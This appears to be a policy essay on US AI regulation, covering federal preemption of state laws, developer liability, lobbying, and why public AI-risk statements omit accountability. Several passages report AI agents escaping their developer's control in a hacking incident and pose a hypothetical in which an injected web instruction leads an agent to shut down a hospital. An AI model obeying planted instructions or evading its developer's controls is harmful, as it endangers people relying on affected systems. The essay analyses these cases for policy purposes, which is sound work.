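President Trump signed executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. It also required the commerce secretary to list the state laws that the administration considers onerous, and states with such laws can lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump argued that American companies were racing against foreign adversaries, that fifty sets of rules were hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The threat to funding may work faster, because a legislature can drop a bill to avoid losing the money.

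In Utah, the administration helped to stop a bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia defeated an incumbent state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

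In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard, create no new federal body to regulate AI, and bar states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws against developers, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, but they could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, calls this restriction "something like a liability shield". The framework's recommendations on child safety also warn Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

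Republicans disagree about developers' liability. Two days before the White House released its AI framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that follows most of the administration's priorities but differs on liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes her approach as punitive and reports that analysts at two free-market think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, welcomed the White House's framework.

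### Trade associations and investors

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposes state bills one at a time while asking Congress for a single national rule. In May 2026 it urged Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, on the grounds that it would fragment regulation. Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

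Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in AI start-ups, has published a detailed alternative, *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm accepts that people who use AI to break the law should face the consequences. It wants courts to presume that users are liable for what a system produces when they prompt it, unless the fault clearly lies with the developer. It also wants lawmakers to consider capping damages and setting a time limit on claims, starting from a product's release. Each defendant would pay damages only in proportion to its share of the fault.

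Under the last of these, the patients in the hospital case could not collect a bankrupt business's share of the damages from the developer. Andreessen Horowitz says such rules protect start-ups, which cannot absorb a large judgment for harm they only partly caused. That is a reasonable concern for a company with ten employees, but the firm doesn't limit the rule to small companies, so OpenAI and Google would benefit too.

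Opponents of new liability rules had more success in Europe. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Technology trade associations had lobbied against it, arguing that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed industry pressure for the withdrawal. Europe's strict liability for software still begins on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

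### Overriding state law

Opponents in the United States first tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the moratorium, said in September that it would return, and executive order 14365 followed in December.

The next attempt, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, offered required audits of large developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed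 the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, replaced the general freeze with a narrower restriction. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors. Those three areas cover most of what Utah's HB 286 would have required, so the section would have blocked most of that bill, which the White House stopped with a letter.

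Section 9(b) does not mention lawsuits, but it could make them harder to win, because incident reports and audits can supply evidence of negligence. If a weak federal duty replaced a strong state one, people could still sue but would have less evidence to support their claims.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit. This is much better for the states, but it gives CCIA little of what it wants, because a company that operates nationally would still have to satisfy the strictest state.

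### Lobbyists and campaign money

In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists (26 per cent of the total) worked on AI at least once, up from 1,332 in 2022. These figures come from *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules. They searched disclosure forms for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so the count includes people who spent most of the year on other subjects, and it doesn't separate supporters of a rule from opponents. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent when each lobbyist was counted once for each client. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and Andreessen Horowitz 42.

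Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, has support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has support from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, which makes its record less impressive.

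The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. In the general election, Leading the Future's network backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost despite $4.8 million of support in the final weeks from a closely linked committee, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Each side lost a contest after spending millions on it, and a national swing to the Democrats makes it hard to tell how much AI money affected any of the results.

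Some of this money is difficult to trace. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) adds that the network has a nonprofit arm that can run ads without naming its donors, and that the campaign for tougher rules has a transparency problem too.

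Opposing regulation may have become a political liability. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman had already backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future still plans to spend again in 2028.

### The race with China

David Sacks, Trump's lead adviser on AI until the spring of 2026, argues that strict rules would let China take the lead. In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quoted him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". He was criticizing the idea of an agency that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* reports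 that House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China in September as a reason to reject an emergency moratorium.

If Sacks is right about the size of the lead, a six-month wait for approval would use up most or all of it. But few accountability rules involve a wait. A developer can keep training while it reports an incident within 72 hours or admits an auditor. Damages come after an accident, so they don't delay development either. The argument is therefore a serious objection to licensing and long pauses, but a poor one to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

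Sacks has also weakened the argument about China himself. When Amodei and Altman called in September for the industry to slow down, he told them to "go ahead" and do so voluntarily, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. A month's delay helps China just as much whether a company chooses it or an official orders it. Sacks could answer that a company knows better than a regulator when a delay is worthwhile, but that would make the dispute mostly about regulators' competence rather than China.

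Another possible reply is to negotiate with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that developers should slow down because nobody knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under control, and it proposes a deal in which China slows down too. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right, that weakens the case for a long American pause, but not the case for making American companies pay for the damage they do.

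### The cost of different state laws

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Hardly any of it comes from avoiding the cost of complying with the laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

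Those assumptions have to be large, because $561 billion over ten years is about $56 billion a year. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents of every dollar the American economy produces, so output would have to be about $330 billion a year higher, or around 1 per cent of the economy. State laws would have to hold back that much growth. If they held back a tenth as much, the extra revenue would be $56 billion over the decade. A forecast of tax revenue also leaves out the harm that the laws prevent.

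The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which do not concern frontier developers. The ones that do are so alike that a developer can write one safety framework for California, New York and Illinois and follow the strictest reporting deadline. The start-ups that Trump mentions in his order earn too little to face the heaviest duties.

CCIA's complaint is fairer when applied to broader laws that reach small businesses, or when two states require incompatible things. Even then, it supports only having a single rule, which a strict federal law would provide just as well as a lenient one would. CCIA needs a separate argument for making that rule minimal.

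### Whether existing liability is enough

Sacks would rather rely on existing law than on regulation. In September he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack, and accused them of wanting an approval process that would supersede that liability. According to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also told Bloomberg that companies should not ask for exemptions from liability in return for making their products safe. But in the same interview he called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent.

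Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and had pointed out that AI companies have no exemption from laws on defective products. But Khan draws a different conclusion, writing in *Slippery slop* that enforcers should use existing law immediately and that Congress should also consider mandatory testing of advanced systems and independent oversight.

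She doubts that current law will be enough because somebody has to enforce it. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she questions whether federal officials will seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president. Private claimants don't depend on those officials, but they have to prove their case. A Lawfare analysis concludes that frontier developers already face considerable liability exposure if their negligence causes physical injury or property damage. However, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold warns that courts may treat a model's unexpected abilities as unforeseeable and decline to hold anyone liable. Developers would benefit most from that defence if the harm came from an ability that no model had shown before.

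The journalist Josh Marshall has no sympathy for Sacks but thinks he has raised the right subject. Marshall's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, in Talking Points Memo, describes the history of the large technology companies as one of externalities, costs that a business imposes on others without paying for them. Existing law is enough only if it makes developers pay those costs, and no court has yet awarded damages against a frontier developer for an accident like the one in the hospital case.

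Most existing liability is state law, so anyone who relies on it should also want to protect it from preemption. Sacks partly defends it by opposing exemptions and any approval process that would replace product liability. But executive order 14365 assigned Trump's special adviser on AI, then Sacks, to help write the administration's recommendations to Congress. The framework that followed would keep general state laws but forbid states to penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct.

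Suppose in the hospital case a criminal planted a malicious instruction on a web page, and the agent read it and shut down the hospital. The state probably could not fine the developer, however careless its safeguards were. The patients could argue that compensation is not a penalty and that negligence is a general law, and they might well be right, but the developer would have a new defence. Punitive damages would be harder for the patients to win because they exist to punish.

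Andreessen Horowitz is less supportive of existing law. It praises the flexibility of ordinary liability but asks Congress to take the lead on liability for AI development, with the presumptions and possible caps described in the firm's guide. Those terms would give the patients a weaker claim than they have today.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes a more consistent position in favour of preemption. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that he supported the ten-year moratorium partly because he thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil replies that a moratorium would replace emerging accountability with a vacuum. Frazier's argument also contradicts Sacks's, because product liability cannot be a reason to do without regulation if courts are not ready to discipline developers. If courts are ready,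 Congress has no reason to restrain them.

### Misuse and open models

Some users of a general-purpose model will try to do harm with it. Andreessen Horowitz concedes that a developer is better placed than a user to change the model's design. But it objects that a developer liable for every misuse would make its model refuse whole categories of requests, including useful ones. It adds that small companies would suffer most, because they cannot afford years of litigation.

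This is a good argument against making developers liable for all misuse. Negligence law does not do that, because it requires only reasonable precautions, and a precaution that ruined the product for honest users would not normally count as reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz would protect developers much more than negligence law does. Its example of clear developer fault is a company that intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing, which very few careless companies do.

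Open models are a harder case because the developer loses control of them on release. Liability for all later uses might lead a company to stop publishing weights, and researchers and small businesses would lose a valuable resource. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts Meta's complaint about SB 1047 in cases where a user has made massive changes to a model, but it is otherwise less favorable to developers.

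How much a modification contributed to the harm seems a better test of the developer's responsibility than whether the weights were public. If a criminal spent months training a harmless model to attack power stations, most of the blame belongs to the criminal. If the model could already do this at release and a user needed only ten minutes to remove the safeguards, the developer should have tested for that. It could not control the model after release, but it chose when to release it and could have tested it first.

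The best-documented accidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved no misuse by a customer or a criminal. A rule shielding developers from responsibility for third parties' misconduct would not apply to them, so the difficulty of controlling misuse is no reason to leave such accidents out of a law.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Sacks said in May 2025 that worries about superintelligence and mass unemployment were legitimate but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker. He told CBS News in September 2026 that the alarm was "becoming a panic", and that political actors had a reason to spread it before an election. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* also reports that he is a venture capitalist whose investments include SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. He therefore has an interest in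 the outcome, though this doesn't mean his view is wrong.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, makes a more careful version of the argument on the podcast ChinaTalk. He was not especially surprised by the hacking, because it involved a thousand copies of a persistent model that had been told to hack and had its safeguards removed. He says even break-ins at banks would often do limited damage, because banks are good at reversing fraud, and he considers the step from there to human extinction very large. On the same episode, the writer Jasmine Sun replies that the Hugging Face incident changed minds because OpenAI had actually failed to control its own agents, whereas earlier warnings had been forecasts or laboratory demonstrations.

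They can both be right. The attack is strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents, but weak evidence about extinction. The possibility of losing control is enough to justify incident reporting, monitoring and liability for break-ins. According to an Axios report cited by LawAI, companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by frontier models. Most may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are without common reporting rules.

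Doubt about the danger is also a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A company pays for a licence or an audit even if its model never hurts anyone, so these rules are wasteful if the risk is tiny. Under liability, a company whose model hurts no one pays for little beyond insurance and legal advice. People who think the danger is exaggerated should therefore find liability easier to accept, except where it makes companies pay for a catastrophe that has not happened, as Weil's punitive damages would.

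### Fear of government control

After Democrats won the midterms, Sacks raised a different objection. He predicted that they would create a federal department to approve frontier models, and that officials would use it to suppress what they considered disinformation. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes his forecast of a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". The proposals Congress has been discussing to block dangerous models don't concern opinions, but an agency that could refuse a release for vague reasons might use that power to influence what a model says.

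The Trump administration has already shown that a government can act without such a department. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

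Officials can therefore misuse emergency powers, deliberately or by mistake, even when Congress has passed no accountability law. A statute would restrain them better than the present arrangement if it named the harms they may consider, required written reasons and gave the company a quick hearing before a judge. The risk of abuse is a good reason to narrowly draft any power to block a model's release. It doesn't apply to rules that give officials no power over what a model says or whether a company may release it, such as a duty to report break-ins or a right for patients to sue.

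### People who want development halted

Some critics object that accountability rules are too permissive. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. For someone who accepts their view of the danger, a licence or a passed audit would be official permission to build something nobody can control, and a right to damages would be worthless if the project went wrong. A modest law might also satisfy the public and make a halt harder to win.

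The objection holds against a law that claims to make superintelligence safe when no auditor knows how to check that. But a halt would need many of the same enforcement measures. Someone would have to find out which companies were training large models, inspect them, protect employees who reported violations, and punish violators. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar all treat accountability as part of a halt. El-Sayed wants a pause in frontier development and an agency that could inspect developers, block releases and order a shutdown. Sanders and Casar would make a pause last until a federal safety agency exists.

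The two aims conflict most clearly when a weak federal law overrides the states. If Congress required little more than reports and barred states from suspending a model, people who want a halt could no longer seek one in state courts. They therefore have a strong reason to oppose such preemption, and so do people who want only stricter rules. Sun describes on ChinaTalk how AI safety campaigners and left-wing critics of the industry, who had long distrusted each other, began to work together after the attack on Hugging Face. She thinks the public broadly wants audits and investigations but has no opinion on details such as embedded evaluators.

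Opposing every accountability rule until a halt is possible would be a mistake. Developers would keep running agents in the meantime, with less supervision, and the people those agents injured would find it harder to get compensation.

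## Why do some public statements on AI risk leave accountability out?

Several of the best-known public statements on the dangers of AI leave out accountability, including some whose organisers have campaigned for it elsewhere. Of seven such statements published between March 2023 and September 2026, only one called for developers to be liable for harm, and none specified a penalty for a company that breaks the rules.

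### What the seven texts asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is the text that mentions liability. It called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called for regulators dedicated to AI, a system of audits and certification, and "liability for AI-caused harm". Fortune (2023) reported the liability demand when the letter came out, so it was part of the original letter.

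Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared in 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let their staff criticise them and report dangers without retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

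Two of the 2026 texts concern the speed of development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and speed limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The White House accord followed later that month.

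| Text | Liability | Outside checks | Penalties | Heads of AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | Audits by independent experts; new regulators | None, though governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not pause | Elon Musk and the heads of some smaller companies, such as Stability AI |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | No | None | None | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; nobody from Meta's leadership |
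| Right to Warn, June 2024 | No | Staff could report to regulators, an independent body or, as a last resort, the public | None | None; it was addressed to them |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No | Scientific consensus and public support, with nobody named to judge either | None | No head of a frontier developer among the prominent names at its launch |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | No | "Strengthen oversight" appears as a reason to buy time | None | Amodei, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
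| We Must Pace the Frontier, September 2026 | Not in its three steps | Evaluators inside each company, which governments should require | Not in its three steps | Amodei wrote it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president |

### The White House accord

The accord is the only one of the seven texts in which several developers make detailed promises about their own conduct. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

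- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and gets problems fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they should operate. The findings go to the company's own board, and the four layers do not require the company to publish them. The developer is therefore accountable mainly to itself, although the outside auditor supplies some of the evidence.

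*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines for safety measures. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies should have their internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and their controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines. The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made ten commitments in Britain that week, called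 the Dumfries House Principles. It is unclear whether those are binding either.

### A text that more people could sign

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the specific risks and remedies.

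This did at least attract famous names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of three frontier developers, none of whom had been among the prominent signatories of the pause letter.

The demand for liability took only four words in the pause letter, so accountability was not left out of other statements to save space. A detailed text does not necessarily put people off either. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by May 2023, while the one-sentence statement began with more than 350, but the numbers are hard to compare because the public could sign the letter, whereas the center was recruiting experts and public figures for the statement. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all of the letter's signatories fully agreed with it, so some people will evidently sign a text that contains a clause they doubt.

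Mowshowitz, who supported *Pacing the Frontier* but did not organise it, gives a similar explanation for it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thinks the statement includes about as much as it could without losing signatories. It asks for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, uses the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and does not spell out the danger of extinction, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could still sign. The same reasoning would explain leaving out liability, but he does not mention any discussion of liability.

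### Awareness before policy

The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both describe their short statements as attempts to create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that others know it too. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet because colleagues seem unconcerned. A statement with a long list of respected signatories can show the researcher that many of them are worried too, even if it doesn't propose any law.

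John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz defended the superintelligence statement on similar grounds in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, arguing that creating common knowledge does not require asking for a particular policy in the short term.

This explains the 22-word statement well, since it asked for nothing more specific than a global priority. It is less convincing for the superintelligence statement, which demanded a ban. Somebody would have to detect and punish violations, and the text does not mention who. The organisers were thinking about oversight, because the Future of Life Institute complained in its press release that companies were pursuing the technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent.

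A wish to raise awareness explains even less about the accord or the *Right to Warn* letter, because both list specific commitments. The letter explains why it focuses on employees. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, its signatories wrote, current and former staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories wanted to achieve accountability through the release of information.

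### What a liability clause would cost the signatories

A company head has an obvious reason not to sign a demand that the company pay for disasters, and the table is consistent with this. The heads of frontier developers signed or wrote four of the texts, none of which mentions liability. Of the three texts they neither signed nor wrote, one mentions it.

But if the liability demand had appeared in one of the seven texts at random, there would have been a three in seven chance (43 per cent) of finding it in that group. The pause letter also differed from the others in asking companies to stop their main research for six months. Amodei objects to that request, and writes in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That would have been enough reason for him not to sign,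 whatever he thought of liability.

Some company heads did accept the pause letter's liability clause. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, signed both the letter and the one-sentence statement while Getty Images was suing his company for using its photographs to train an image generator. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, also signed the letter. The clause covered liability only in general terms, without specifying negligence or strict liability, so each of them could imagine the version he preferred.

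A clause preserving ordinary negligence law would probably not have kept Amodei from signing in 2026 either. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that developers should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that responsibility should be "apportioned based on fault". If he means that each company should pay only for its own share, he agrees with Andreessen Horowitz on that point. Strict liability, or a duty to cover another company's share, would be a better test of what he is willing to sign.

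Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than the accord he signed. He said AI companies should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He risked little by saying this, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and its customers would usually have to pay for the damage.

Organisers may plausibly have left liability out to keep signatories, particularly in the accord, whose signatories were also the companies making the promises. But this explanation is inferred from the signatories' interests, not from anything they have said. The drafts are not public, and there is no public account of an organiser removing a liability clause for this reason.

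### Whether liability works against extinction

Someone who fears human extinction might leave out liability because nobody would survive to sue. Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and works at OpenAI, holds a milder version of this view. Before the statement appeared, he wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and "market-ish incentives like tort liability" are often poor at reducing the risk of rare catastrophes, and that such risks often need deliberate regulation. His view could explain why a statement leaves out liability, but not why one would also leave out regulation. Ball was also only one of more than a thousand signatories, and his article does not explain how the organisers chose their words.

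The organisers of the other statements seem to have thought that accountability could help prevent disasters, even if it could do nothing after an extinction. The Future of Life Institute asked for liability in 2023, in a letter that warned of losing control of civilisation, and in July 2026 it published a model bill on strict liability for catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was an official sponsor of SB 1047, which included a duty of care and large penalties.

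### Whether the demand came later

Organisers may also leave a demand out because they plan to make it once they have public attention. The Center for AI Safety's record fits this explanation. The center published its statement in May 2023, and within a year its political arm was sponsoring a detailed bill. Hendrycks had already called for guardrails and new institutions in the press release for the statement.

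The Future of Life Institute's record is harder to explain, because the institute demanded liability in 2023, left it out of the 2025 statement and returned to it in 2026. The institute seems to write different texts for different purposes. In October 2023 it also joined Encode, an advocacy group then called Encode Justice, in asking Congress for three specific policies, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. That letter was about licensing AI and is not among the institute's most famous texts.

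Amodei argued that there was not enough time to wait for laws. In a September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Leaving liability out of his three steps did not mean that he opposed it, since he had already ruled out immunity for developers in Anthropic's June framework. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise.

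The accord contains a similar but vaguer promise, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg called the document "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). But the steps that might become law do not include paying anyone who is harmed. The December deadlines made the promises more precise but added no consequence for breaking them.

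Seven texts cannot show which explanation is right, because organisers chose whom to approach and people chose whether to sign. Mowshowitz relays one count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its DeepMind division. The texts are also not independent, since one institute organised two and Amodei signed or wrote four. To find out whether a liability clause deters people from signing, an organiser would have to send versions with and without it to similar groups chosen at random, which nobody appears to have done.

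### Encode and *Pacing the Frontier*

Encode helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for international coordination but mentions neither liability nor penalties. The omission does not mean that Encode has no interest in holding companies to account. Three months after the statement, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Encode had also officially sponsored SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

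The same is true of some individuals. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 and wants companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed that statement, which doesn't mention liability, and in the same spring signed the pause letter, which does.

Encode's record does not show that every signatory wanted accountability, since OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* a few months after supporting the Illinois liability shield. A supporter and an opponent of the shield could both sign because the text did not mention the subject. A signatory's actions on actual bills are much better evidence of their position.

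### The critics

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a George Washington University professor who studies technology and politics, objects to letting Amodei set the terms. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and credits Amodei with admitting it. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Like Rosenbacke and colleagues, Karpf rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, in his case because only the supervisors have serious government penalties behind them.

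Karpf is right about the missing penalties. Amodei did ask governments to require evaluators at other companies, but without a penalty this would do little about a company that ignored the evaluators. The listing is weaker evidence because it shows only that Amodei had a financial interest, not that the interest shaped his essay. He also later delayed training a model and supported tort liability.

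Mathias Biilmann would let courts and the public set the pace by holding companies responsible for accidents, rather than rely on an agreement among the companies. Senator Josh Hawley also wants legal consequences, and previewed the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after six companies signed the accord. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", Common Dreams reported.

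This criticism predates the accord. In March 2023, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded to the pause letter by stating that industry self-regulation was not enough and that people harmed by AI needed accountability and redress. The criticism was unfair to the pause letter, which had asked for regulators, audits and liability, but it applies much better to the accord.

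### The defence

Supporters of the short statements reply that a statement need not cover everything a bill would. Mowshowitz argues that governments and companies must prepare the means of slowing down before they need them, and that people who disagree about everything else can still agree on that. Trying to settle who pays for a cyberattack might have lost those people's support and gained nothing, since a statement cannot change the law.

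This is a fair defence of texts meant to raise awareness, but a general statement commits its signatories to very little. In 2023 Altman endorsed the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later he told senators that government approval of models before release would be disastrous.

The accord needs a different defence because its signatories made specific promises. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. It also predicts that audits will help courts tell a careless developer from one that had an unavoidable accident. However, it criticises the accord for leaving unclear when the government can intervene.

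The first argument holds for only some promises. The commission could easily show that a company had no outside auditor by the deadline, but proving that the company's internal controls were not "robust" would be much harder. A first breach also would not usually bring a fine.

The second argument is better. In the hospital case, the patients could point out that the developer had promised to ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They could also ask the court for the auditor's report. If the auditor had warned about weak monitoring and the company had ignored the warning, the patients would have strong evidence of negligence. The accord could therefore make liability easier to enforce even though it doesn't mention liability.

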